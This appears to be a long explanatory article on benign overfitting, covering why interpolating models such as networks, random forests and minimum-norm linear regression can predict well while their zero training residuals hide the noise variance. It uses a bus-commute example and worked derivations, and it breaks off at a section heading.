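# Benign overfitting and variance estimation: why models that fit noise can predict well and still misjudge uncertainty

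## The conditional mean, the conditional variance and what it means to fit noise

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every outcome in its training data exactly, including random noise, and still predicts new cases well. Neural networks and random forests, two widely used kinds of prediction model, can come close to this. Variance estimation means estimating how widely outcomes scatter around a prediction, so that a forecast of 40 minutes can carry a margin of, say, 15 minutes either way. A common way to measure the scatter is to check how far the training outcomes lie from the model's predictions, but those distances are all zero when the model fits its training data exactly.

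*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that output a mean and a variance for each input. Many existing training methods gave good results across several kinds of data, provided that the researchers then rescaled the variances on held-out data. Without that step, the variances shrank to near zero and the uncertainty estimates for new cases were extremely poor. Economists forecasting inflation have met the same problem. *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2022) reports that a deep network's training residuals are so easily "reduced to dust" that a second model cannot learn the variance from them.

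### Outcomes that vary when the inputs do not

Suppose a bus passenger records the departure time x and the duration y of every trip to work for several months. Trips that leave at 8:00 do not all take the same time, because traffic lights, queues at the door and the weather differ from day to day. Say that they average 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, while trips that leave at 22:00 average 25 minutes with a standard deviation of 2. The standard regression model for such data is

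y = f(x) + ε, with E[ε | x] = 0 and Var(ε | x) = σ²(x).

Here f(x) is the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. For the bus, it is 40 minutes at 8:00 and 25 at 22:00. The remainder ε is the noise. Its variance σ²(x), called the conditional variance or noise variance, is 64 squared minutes at 8:00 and 4 at 22:00. Noise is homoskedastic if its variance is the same for all inputs, in which case we can write it as σ², and heteroskedastic if the variance changes with the input, as it does for the bus.

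Noise in this sense can come from causes missing from x as well as from measurement error. Rain can delay a journey, for example, but x holds only the departure time, so the effect of the rain becomes part of ε. Adding rainfall to the inputs would define a different conditional mean and a conditional variance that is, on average, no larger. Overfitting can make the estimate of σ²(x) worse, but for a fixed list of inputs σ²(x) itself is a property of the data and does not depend on the model or training method.

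### Training error, test error and excess risk

Write f̂ for the fitted model. Its training error is the average squared difference between outcome and prediction over the cases that went into the fit, and each single difference yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ) is a training residual. Its test error is the expected squared difference on a new case from the same source. For a new trip the difference has two parts:

y − f̂(x) = ε + (f(x) − f̂(x)).

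Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because the noise in a new trip has mean zero at every departure time and played no role in fitting f̂. What remains is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = E[σ²(x)] + E[(f̂(x) − f(x))²].

Expected squared test error is therefore the noise variance, averaged over inputs, plus a term that depends on the model. *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?* (Arnould, Boyer and Scornet, 2022) defines this term, the excess risk, as the mean squared distance between the prediction and the conditional mean. If the model predicts 43 minutes for the 8:00 bus, its expected squared error there is 64 + 9 = 73, compared with 64 for a perfect model.

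The argument fails on the training cases because the fitted model depends on the noise in their outcomes. The product therefore no longer averages to zero, and training error can fall below the noise variance, even to zero.

### Fitting a network, a tree and a forest

A feed-forward neural network computes its prediction in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function s to the result, so a network with L layers has the form f̂(x) = s_L(W_L s_{L−1}(… s₁(W₁x) …)). Training starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss on the training data (the squared error, for instance). Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, computes each step from a small batch of cases. Because the problem is nonlinear, these steps are not guaranteed to lead to the best fit.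 Yet in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) report that simple gradient methods find near-perfect fits very regularly, and they conjecture that this happens because the networks have more weights than training cases. A practitioner who does not want a perfect fit can stop training sooner, which is called early stopping.

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes. The usual algorithm splits the training cases into two groups, choosing the variable and cut-off that make the outcomes within each group most similar, then splits each group in the same way. The final groups are the leaves of the tree, and in regression the prediction for a new case is the average training outcome in its leaf. In the bus data, the first cut might fall at 9:30, when the morning rush ends. Averaging thirty trips in a leaf removes most of their noise, but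 a leaf with one trip predicts that trip's exact duration, including its noise. Arnould and colleagues note that a regression tree that fits its data exactly can have at most one training case in each leaf, because continuous noise makes every outcome different.

A random forest combines many such trees, as described in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015). For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample, which is n cases picked at random, with repeats allowed, from the n training cases. It then grows a deep tree on that sample, considering only a random selection of the input variables at each split. The forest's prediction is the average over the trees, or their majority vote when the outcome is a class. A single deep tree has little systematic error but changes a great deal with the sample. Averaging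 reduces that instability, and the random choice of variables reduces it further by making the trees less alike. Each bootstrap sample misses about 37% of the training cases, so the forest's prediction for a training case mixes trees that were grown with its outcome and trees that were not. In a vote, the trees that contain the case usually outnumber the others, and the forest reproduces the label. In an average, the trees that lack the case can still shift the prediction away from its outcome. Arnould and colleagues therefore drop the bootstrap in their theory, so that if every tree fits all the data exactly, the forest does too.

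### Three kinds of overfitting

Interpolation means that f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training case. This does not constrain predictions at other inputs, where most new cases fall. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore classify methods by what happens to the error on new data as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero, tempered if it converges to a positive finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. Classification error is bounded, so catastrophic overfitting in classification means doing no better than random guessing, which has an error of 1 − 1/K for K equally common classes.

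The one-nearest-neighbour rule is an example of the tempered case. It predicts for each new case the outcome of the most similar training case. With enough data, the neighbour of a new 8:00 trip is another 8:00 trip with the same conditional mean, so the prediction is f(x) plus the neighbour's noise. The excess risk is the variance of that noise, 64 squared minutes, and the total squared error is 128, twice the minimum. More data does not help, because every prediction still includes the noise of one trip. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring points is also tempered, while a single polynomial forced through all the points is catastrophic, because its swings between them grow as points are added. A benign interpolator has to stay near f almost everywhere and depart from it only very close to the training points.

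Training error is no guide to which of these has happened. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared several classifiers on an artificial task with 4,096 training cases, one informative input and 16 irrelevant ones. Random label flips put the lowest achievable error at 0.15. All the classifiers had a training error of 0.001, but their excess risks were far apart:

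| Method | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting (trees added in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones) | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Single full-depth tree | 0.001 | 0.131 |

The forest is thus wrong on about 15.5% of new cases and the single tree on about 28%. These numbers alone do not prove that the forest is benign, because they come from one sample size and the three categories describe the limit as the sample size grows to infinity.

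### From the classical advice to double descent

For most of the history of statistics, the standard advice was not to fit noise. The reasoning was that as a family of models becomes richer, test error first falls because the model captures more of f, then rises because the model begins to follow the noise. This gives a U-shaped curve, with the best model size at the bottom. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook from 2001, says that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) cite this sentence as the accepted view in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Wyner and colleagues attribute the aversion to statisticians' habit of dividing data into a smooth signal and noise. Computer scientists who worked on image recognition had less reason to share it, because a picture of a cat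 is seldom ambiguous.

There were early exceptions. In 1967 Cover and Hart showed that the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no training error, has an error rate on new cases that approaches at most twice the lowest possible rate as the training data grow. In the 1990s researchers noticed that AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, often kept improving on new cases after its training error reached zero.

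Neural networks turned these exceptions into a general problem. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, it labelled 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. With random training labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about the level of guessing. The network could therefore memorise pure noise, yet it learned the real pattern when there was one. The result with the original labels is little guide to how much noise harms prediction, since those labels are mostly right. When the researchers corrupted a share of them, test error rose steadily with that share.

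In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found that a model does not have to be deep to fit noise and still predict well. They used kernel machines, which amount to linear regression on a very large set of features computed from the inputs. On six real and two synthetic datasets, machines with zero or near-zero training error predicted well, even after the researchers added a lot of label noise.

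Belkin, Hsu and colleagues combined the old and new observations in one curve, known as double descent. As a model grows, its test error follows the classical U until the model is just large enough to interpolate the training data. The error peaks there and then falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They proposed that larger model families contain smoother functions that still pass through every training point, and that common training methods tend to find them.

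The name "benign overfitting" comes from work on linear regression that Peter Bartlett and colleagues published in 2020. Some people object to it because many take "overfitting" to imply bad predictions, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses "benign interpolation" instead. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin use "overfitting" literally, to mean fitting the data better than one should expect to, and it has that meaning here. The old advice to stop training before a model fits the noise is still right for some models. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) gives exact learning curves for kernel models trained on a mixture of informative and random labels. For some kernels, test error reaches a minimum and then rises, so early stopping is necessary, but for others full interpolation gives a lower test error than stopping at any earlier point.

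### Three quantities called variance

So far, "variance" has meant the noise variance σ²(x), the spread of outcomes among cases with the same inputs. Estimating it is the main subject here. The literature also uses the word for two other quantities, and confusing the three makes many statements about overfitting sound contradictory.

One is the variance of the fitted model. If the passenger had kept records in different months, the same training method would have produced a different f̂. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, write the expected squared distance between prediction and conditional mean, over repeated training samples D, as

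E_D[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] = E_D[(f̂(x) − E_D[f̂(x)])²] + (E_D[f̂(x)] − f(x))².

The first term on the right is the model's variance, which averaging trees reduces. The second is its squared bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over samples. Noise in the training outcomes contributes to the model's variance, so two months with identical departure times would still give different fitted models. But the model's variance is a different quantity from σ²(x), and it can shrink towards zero with more data while σ²(x) stays the same. It also varies with x even when the noise variance is constant, since predictions are less stable where training cases are scarce.

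The other is the total predictive variance, which a prediction interval for a new outcome needs. Given a collection of plausible models θ, each with a mean μ_θ(x) and a noise variance σ²_θ(x), *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) obtains it from the law of total variance:

Var[Y | x] = E_θ[σ²_θ(x)] + Var_θ[μ_θ(x)].

The first term is the average noise variance, often called aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement among the models about the mean, often called epistemic uncertainty. Suppose predictions for the 8:00 bus are unbiased and vary between training samples with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The total variance is then 64 + 9 = 73, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.5 minutes.

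Both terms need an estimate, and the noise estimate commonly comes from the training data. The main regression experiments in *Ribbon* (2026), for example, form each method's predictive distribution by adding random noise to draws of the conditional mean, with a noise variance computed from the training residuals. This is reasonable as long as the fitted model leaves the noise in its residuals. A model that interpolates has training residuals of zero, so its estimated noise variance is also zero. The bus forecast's variance would then include only the 9 squared minutes of disagreement between models, and a nominal 95% interval would extend about 6 minutes either side of the prediction. If journey times follow a normal distribution, only about half of new trips would fall inside that interval.

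## Why fitted noise erases training residuals but can spare new predictions

A short calculation shows how a model can have training residuals of zero and still predict new cases well. It applies to linear smoothers, which predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

f̂(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + w₂(x)y₂ + … + w_n(x)y_n.

In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) allow a linear smoother's weights to depend on x and the training inputs, but not on the training outcomes. Averaging the 10 trips with the nearest departure times is a linear smoother, because the departure times alone determine which trips get a weight of 1/10. Ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, are also linear smoothers.

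### The expected error in training and on new data

Suppose that the noise has constant variance σ² and is independent from case to case, and write ε_j for the noise in training outcome y_j. The bias

b(x) = f(x) − Σ_j w_j(x) f(x_j)

is the error that would remain if the training outcomes had no noise. For a new outcome y = f(x) + ε,

y − f̂(x) = b(x) + ε − Σ_j w_j(x) ε_j.

The new noise ε is independent of the training noise, so the cross terms in the expected square vanish:

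E[(y − f̂(x))²] = b(x)² + σ²[1 + Σ_j w_j(x)²].

Now take training case i, and write w_ij for the weight of outcome j in the prediction at x_i. The weight w_ii, which a case's outcome has in its own prediction, is the leverage of that case. Here ε_i occurs twice, once in the outcome and once, multiplied by w_ii, in the prediction, and the two partly cancel:

y_i − f̂(x_i) = b(x_i) + (1 − w_ii)ε_i − Σ_{j≠i} w_ij ε_j,

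E[(y_i − f̂(x_i))²] = b(x_i)² + σ²[(1 − w_ii)² + Σ_{j≠i} w_ij²].

For a fresh outcome at the same input x_i, the bias and the weights on the other cases are the same as for the training outcome. The expected squared prediction error therefore exceeds the expected squared training residual by σ²[1 + w_ii² − (1 − w_ii)²] = 2σ²w_ii. If the noise variance changes with the input, the difference is 2σ²(x_i)w_ii.

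An interpolating smoother returns y_i at x_i whatever the outcomes are, so its leverage there is 1 and its other weights are 0. The bias is therefore also 0, and so is the expected squared training residual, for any σ². But interpolation fixes the weights only at the n training inputs. At a new input x, noise adds σ² Σ_j w_j(x)² to the expected squared error, which is small if the smoother spreads its weight over many training cases. If m weights sum to one, their squares sum to at least 1/m, with equality when the weights are equal.

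### An illustration with ten neighbours

Suppose σ² = 1 and the training cases lie so close together that neighbours have almost the same conditional mean and the bias is negligible. The illustrative numbers below come from the two formulas, not from an experiment.

One rule averages the outcomes of the 10 nearest training cases, which include the case itself at a training input. Every weight is 0.1, so the expected training error is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 and the expected error on new data is 1 + 10 × 0.1² = 1.10. A modified version returns the recorded outcome at each training input and still averages 10 neighbours everywhere else. The table compares both versions with the one-nearest-neighbour rule.

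| Rule | Training error | Error for a fresh outcome at a training input | Error at a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 neighbours | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| The same, but with the recorded outcome at training inputs | 0 | 2 | 1.10 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0 | 2 | about 2 |

The change removes every training residual without changing the error at new inputs. If the number of neighbours k grows with the sample size, but slowly enough that the neighbours still move closer to x, the excess risk 1/k goes to zero and the altered rule is a benign interpolator.

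The altered rule is artificial, since its prediction jumps at every training input, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that a similar method turns any estimator into an interpolator. It adds a spike at each data point, narrow enough to contribute almost nothing to the average squared error. Some kernel smoothers have such spikes built in. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) describes similar behaviour in interpolating random forests, which act like one nearest neighbour on the training data but can act like an average of several neighbours at new inputs.

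Negligible bias is a strong assumption when there are many input variables and few cases. Curth simulated nearest-neighbour prediction with 100 training cases, five input variables and a nonlinear conditional mean. Without noise, using one nearest neighbour gave no error at the training inputs, but it did worse at new inputs than averaging over a moderate number of neighbours. The closest training case can be some distance from the new input, and the average position of several neighbours may be nearer. Because interpolation makes the training residuals zero, they show neither this bias nor any noise in the data.

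### Optimism and degrees of freedom

Statisticians studied the gap of 2σ²w_ii long before anyone trained networks to interpolate. Bradley Efron used the word "optimism" for the amount by which training error understates the error for fresh outcomes at the same inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write its expected value as

optimism = (2/n) Σ_i Cov(y_i, f̂(x_i)).

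For a linear smoother each covariance is σ²w_ii, so the optimism is the average of the gaps derived above. The effective degrees of freedom of a fit are the sum of the covariances divided by σ², which for a linear smoother equals the sum of the leverages. Ordinary least squares with p coefficients has p degrees of freedom, the 10-neighbour average has n/10 and one nearest neighbour has n. Mallows's Cp, a 1973 criterion for choosing between regression models, adds the least-squares optimism 2σ²p/n to the training error to estimate the error on fresh outcomes.

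Every interpolator has exactly n degrees of freedom, because f̂(x_i) = y_i and the covariance of an outcome with itself is σ². *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) points out that Cp and the related criteria AIC and BIC cannot rank interpolators, because they all have the same training error and the same complexity. If we know σ², Cp gives a prediction error of 2σ² for each of them. This is correct for fresh outcomes at the training inputs but can be far too high for new inputs.

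Rosset and Tibshirani divide the difference in prediction error between new and training inputs into an excess bias and an excess variance. They prove that neither can be negative in ordinary least squares, so outcomes are on average at least as hard to predict at new inputs as at training inputs. Interpolating smoothers can reverse this, and a benign interpolator predicts fresh outcomes worse at its training inputs than at new ones. The excess variance of an interpolating smoother is σ² times the average of (Σ_j w_j(x)² − 1), which comes to −0.9σ² for the altered 10-neighbour rule.

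### Good and bad interpolators with the same residuals

Since all interpolators have zero residuals, any difference in their noise error must come from the weights at new inputs. Luan and colleagues calculated a measure of complexity from these weights for several interpolators with a single input. Their values imply that noise adds σ² to the error of one nearest neighbour, but only 0.67σ² to the error of straight lines drawn between neighbouring points. Each prediction from a line uses only two outcomes, so more data cannot lower this figure.

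They also tried splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, on 21 evenly spaced training inputs. The noise contribution is 0.86σ² for pieces of degree 3 and 2.24σ² for degree 11, more than twice that of one nearest neighbour. When weights sum to one, their squares can sum to more than one only if some weights are negative. The degree-11 spline therefore adds some outcomes and subtracts others, which amplifies their noise. All these curves pass through every training point, so the training residuals are zero and don't reveal the extra noise in the degree-11 spline's predictions.

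Patil and colleagues propose a measure of degrees of freedom that distinguishes between interpolators. It is the number of coefficients at which ordinary least squares, on data that suit it, would have the same gap between training error and error at new inputs as the fitted model. In one example, they fitted linear regressions with up to 300 features to 100 cases. Once there were more than 100 features, they chose the smallest coefficients that interpolate. The classical degrees of freedom rose to 100 and stayed there, while a version of the new measure that leaves out bias fell as they added more features. The best-predicting model was one of the interpolators. But the measure does not supply an estimate of the noise variance, σ², because calculating it already requires one, along with an estimate of prediction error, for instance from cross-validation. Patil and colleagues consider σ²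 at least as hard to estimate as prediction error, and suggest using the prediction error of the best available model in place of σ².

### Fresh outcomes at the training inputs

Even when overfitting is benign, an interpolator's estimate of f(x_i) at a training input is y_i, which is wrong by ε_i. If the only recorded 8:00 trip took 52 minutes, the model predicts 52 minutes for 8:00, although the conditional mean is 40. Averaged over possible records, the expected squared error for another 8:00 trip is twice the noise variance, as with one nearest neighbour. Patil and colleagues express this contrast as a limit in which the excess error of an interpolator that generalises tends to zero at new inputs but remains σ² at the training inputs.

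Curth concludes that interpolating noisy data can never be benign when a model predicts new outcomes at its training inputs, and suggests that this helps explain why statisticians took so long to notice double descent. Much classical theory assumes a fixed design, in which future outcomes occur at the inputs already observed. In a simulation, Curth added features to a linear regression with 100 training cases. Beyond 100 features, the error at new inputs fell from its peak, but the error for fresh outcomes at the training inputs stayed constant.

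How much this matters depends on how often inputs recur. Departure times recorded to the millisecond almost never repeat, but times rounded to the minute do. Suppose that 30% of new trips share a departure time with exactly one training trip, and the other 70% have new departure times. With σ² = 1, the altered 10-neighbour rule then has an expected error of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1.10 = 1.37, compared with 1.10 for the ordinary average. Curth warns in particular about continuous characteristics recorded in two categories, since people who differ then have identical inputs. Researchers in causal inference often estimate a regression function as an intermediate step, and the same problem arises if they evaluate it at the training points. They usually fit it on one part of the sample and evaluate it on another, and Curth advises them to keep doing so.

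Repeated inputs with different outcomes in the training data make exact interpolation impossible. If two 8:00 trips took 35 and 47 minutes, no function of departure time can pass through both. The closest fit in squared error is their average, 41, which leaves residuals of −6 and 6. When m trips share a departure time, each has a leverage of 1/m in their average and an expected squared residual of σ²(1 − 1/m), so the residuals retain some information about the noise. Benign interpolation therefore occurs mainly with inputs that seldom or never recur, such as continuous measurements or images.

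### Why the usual correction becomes 0/0

Textbook regression does not take training residuals at face value. In ordinary least squares the squared weights at x_i sum to the leverage, Σ_j w_ij² = w_ii. If the model has no bias, the expected squared residual formula then simplifies to σ²(1 − w_ii). Added up over the training cases, this is σ²(n − p), so the estimate

σ̂² = Σ_i (y_i − f̂(x_i))² / (n − p)

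is correct on average. With 100 cases and 50 coefficients, the average squared residual is only half of σ², and the correction doubles it. The same principle works for the 10-neighbour average, where 0.90/(1 − 0.1) = 1.

As p approaches n, the correction scales up an ever smaller residual sum of squares. With 99 coefficients and 100 cases, only one degree of freedom is left. The estimate is still correct on average, but if the noise is normal, its standard deviation is √2σ², which is larger than the variance it estimates. With 100 coefficients, the estimate becomes 0/0. Datasets with noise variances of 1 and 100 would then both have residuals of zero, so no correction factor could recover their variances from the residuals.

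A related shortcut fails in the same way. In least squares and ridge regression, dividing a case's training residual by one minus its leverage gives the residual the case would have had if it had been left out of the fit. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, note that this ratio is 0/0 for every case under the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact linear fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. They obtain a usable formula for the held-out residuals by letting the ridge penalty shrink to zero. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, base a variance estimator on held-out residuals, and its estimates tend to be too large for interpolators.

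The same problem arises when the noise variance changes with x. A common way to estimate σ²(x) is to fit one model to the outcomes and a second model to the first model's squared training residuals. If the first model interpolates, those residuals are all zero, and a flexible second model fits them perfectly by predicting zero variance everywhere, for both the 8:00 bus and the 22:00 bus.

When the first model does not interpolate, the second model learns a mixture of noise and leverage. Suppose the first model averages all trips that left within five minutes of the time in question, and the record has 32 trips close to 8:00 but only two close to 22:00. The expected squared residuals are about 64 × 31/32 = 62 at 8:00 and 4 × 1/2 = 2 at 22:00. The variance estimate is therefore nearly right where there are many trips, but half the true value where there are only two. A lone trip at 23:30 would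 have a residual of zero, so the second model would learn to estimate zero variance at that time.

### When the outcomes determine the weights

Trees and neural networks are not linear smoothers. A regression tree predicts a weighted average of training outcomes, but it uses those outcomes to choose its splits, so its weights depend on the noise. The cross terms that vanished in the derivation may not vanish for a tree, and the formulas in terms of w_ii are only approximate.

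A very small tree shows how adding up leverages can lead to an underestimate of the noise variance. Take three cases with inputs x₁ < x₂ < x₃, outcomes that are pure noise with a standard normal distribution, and a tree with one split. If we fix the split between x₁ and x₂ in advance, the tree is a linear smoother with leverages 1, 1/2 and 1/2. It has 2 degrees of freedom, and its squared residuals sum to 1 on average. If the algorithm instead chooses whichever of the two possible splits fits better, the leverages in the finished tree still add up to 2, but the expected sum of squared residuals falls to 1 − √3/π, or about 0.45. The covariance definition gives 2.55 degrees of freedom. Someone who counted two leaves and divided by 3 − 2 would estimate a noise variance of 0.45 on average when the true value is 1, because searching for the better split fits extra noise that the sum of the leverages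 does not include.

A network has no explicit weights on the training outcomes. If its predictions change smoothly with those outcomes and the noise is normal, the derivative of f̂(x_i) with respect to y_i can substitute for leverage. Charles Stein showed that the expected sum of these derivatives then equals the degrees of freedom.

The covariance formula for optimism holds for any prediction method, as Patil and colleagues emphasise. A tree or network that interpolates has zero training error, so its expected squared error for fresh outcomes at its training inputs is exactly 2σ², just as it is for an interpolating linear smoother. Only the error at new inputs needs a separate analysis for each type of model. Curth reports that benign interpolators among linear regressions, random forests and neural networks all use substantially fewer effective parameters for new cases than for training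 cases, by a measure that extends degrees of freedom to individual predictions.

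## Linear and kernel models: where the fitted noise goes

Theorists understand an interpolator's weights at new inputs best for linear regression with more features than training cases. In that setting, the fitted noise goes into the coefficients and does little harm if it spreads over many features that barely vary. Kernel models can hold the noise in narrow spikes around the training points.

### The minimum-norm interpolator

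Suppose the conditional mean is a linear function of p features, each with mean zero, and there are only n < p training cases. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the outcomes in a vector y. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm interpolator, is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Few people choose this estimator deliberately, but common methods produce it. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin explain in their survey that gradient descent on the squared error, started with all coefficients at zero, converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, and only one exact fit is such a combination. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. The matrix that multiplies y depends only on the inputs, so the estimator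 is a linear smoother.

### An illustration with 10,000 irrelevant features

The numbers in this example come from the formula above and a few approximations, not from an experiment. The training set has n = 100 cases with noise variance σ². One useful feature has variance 1 and a true coefficient θ. The other p = 10,000 features are irrelevant, with true coefficients of zero. They are independent, each with variance 1/p, so their variances add up to 1.

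Write z for the 100 values of the useful feature, a for its fitted coefficient, W for the 100 × 10,000 matrix of irrelevant features and b for their fitted coefficients. Whatever the value of a, the irrelevant features have to fit the remainder r = y − az exactly. The smallest coefficients that do so satisfy

‖b‖² = rᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹r.

Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is a sum of 10,000 squares and comes to about 1. The other entries have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The matrix is therefore close to the identity, with eigenvalues between about 0.8 and 1.2, so ‖b‖² is close to ‖r‖².

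The minimum-norm interpolator thus chooses a to minimise approximately a² + ‖y − az‖². This is ridge regression on the useful feature alone, with a penalty of 1, although nobody put a penalty in. Its solution is

a = zᵀy / (zᵀz + 1) ≈ (100/101)θ + zᵀε/101,

because zᵀz is about 100. The useful coefficient shrinks by about 1%, which adds only 0.0001θ² to the test error. The noise in a adds 100σ²/101², or about 0.01σ². Ordinary least squares on the useful feature would have almost the same noise error.

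The irrelevant features fit the rest of the noise, so ‖b‖² ≈ ‖r‖² ≈ 99σ². Their contribution to the prediction for a new case has variance ‖b‖²/p, or about nσ²/p = 0.01σ². In total, noise in the training data adds 0.02σ² to the expected squared error, half of it from interpolation.

The same coefficients have a much larger effect on the training cases. Since WWᵀ is nearly the identity, b is roughly the sum of the training cases' irrelevant feature vectors, each multiplied by that case's remainder. Each training case's vector has a squared length of about 1, so b adds the case's full remainder to its prediction. A new case's vector is nearly at right angles to all 100 training vectors. Its product with each has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the 100 terms, with random signs, add up to about 0.1σ. The coefficients therefore absorb the training noise, which no longer appears in the residuals.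 Refitting the model without a case makes that case's noise reappear in its prediction error.

A more accurate formula shows how the test error added by noise depends on the number of irrelevant features. Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026), in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, use a standard approximation that needs only the variances λᵢ of uncorrelated features. If κ solves Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n and D = Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)², then the noise adds σ²D/(n − D) to the test error. The table applies this formula to the example, with the total variance of the irrelevant features held at 1.

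| Irrelevant features | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.12σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.020σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.011σ² |

Interpolation adds as much prediction error as using one nearest neighbour when there are 200 irrelevant features, but almost none when there are 100,000. In a related result, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) prove in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* that fitting the noise adds some unavoidable error to every linear interpolator, even one chosen with knowledge of the true coefficients. Under mild conditions, this unavoidable error goes to zero as the number of features grows.

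For the model to predict well, the irrelevant features must have low variance as well as being numerous. If each had variance 1 instead of 1/10,000, WWᵀ would be about 10,000 times the identity, and the implied ridge penalty would be 10,000. The useful coefficient would shrink to 100/10,100, or about 1% of its true value. The model would still fit every training outcome but would have almost no ability to predict new ones. Muthukumar and colleagues describe this as the signal "bleeding" into other features.

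### Effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned these two requirements into a general theorem. Features are usually correlated, so the theorem replaces them with uncorrelated combinations, ordered by variance λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … . These variances are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. For the directions that remain after the k strongest, Bartlett, Long and colleagues define two effective ranks:

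r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both ranks are counts of the remaining directions, adjusted for unequal variances. They equal the number of remaining directions when all of these have the same variance, and are close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Beyond that point, the weak directions are numerous and even enough to act together like a ridge penalty. Up to constant factors, the expected error from noise is then

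σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual contribution to the excess risk from estimating k* coefficients from n cases. The term n/R_{k*} is the contribution from noise fitted in the weak directions, and it is small when their effective number far exceeds n. If k* is not small compared with n, the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ². In the example, r₀ = 2 and r₁ = R₁ = 10,000, so k* = 1 for any b up to 100. The expression gives σ²(0.01 + 0.01), which agrees with the direct calculation.

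The upper bound also has a term for the distortion of the signal, which is proportional to the square root of r₀/n when r₀ is below n. In the example this term is about 0.14θ², far above the actual 0.0001θ². A later bound by Tsigler and Bartlett, reproduced in the survey, is much tighter. It divides the weak directions' total variance by n, squares the result, and multiplies it by the squared coefficient, which gives θ²(1/100)² = 0.0001θ².

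The theorem assumes that the uncorrelated directions are also independent and have no heavy tails. The noise variance σ²(x) may depend on x, as long as it has a positive lower bound and the noise has no heavy tails either. The theorem's bounds, however, use only overall limits on the noise.

For a fixed, infinite list of features, few patterns of variances make overfitting benign. If λ_k is proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 exactly and β > 1, so that the variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are much looser if the list of features can grow with the sample. Bartlett, Long and colleagues start with variances that fall exponentially and add a small constant variance to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance grows more slowly than n without being exponentially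 small. The 10,000 irrelevant features are an example of such added variance.

Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the true coefficients. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, give the current necessary and sufficient conditions for the minimum-norm interpolator. In addition to the conditions on the two noise terms, the implied penalty must barely shrink the strong coefficients, and the weak directions must contain almost no signal. If the conditional mean depended on a combination of the 10,000 weak features, the interpolator would mostly miss it.

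Other ways of choosing among exact fits give different results. Minimising the sum of absolute coefficients suits problems in which few features matter, but it also concentrates the fitted noise in few features, where it does more harm. Adamczak and colleagues cite a result for n² features of equal variance, only one of which is relevant. Under this absolute-value rule, the excess risk falls only as σ²/log n, while minimising a norm slightly closer to the Euclidean one brings it near σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors. Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the trade-off with a two-step method that first estimates the signal with few features and then spreads the leftover noise over many. Benign interpolation results proved for normally distributed features may not hold for other distributions, because *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that non-normal data can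 behave very differently under the absolute-value rule.

### A tiny change in the features

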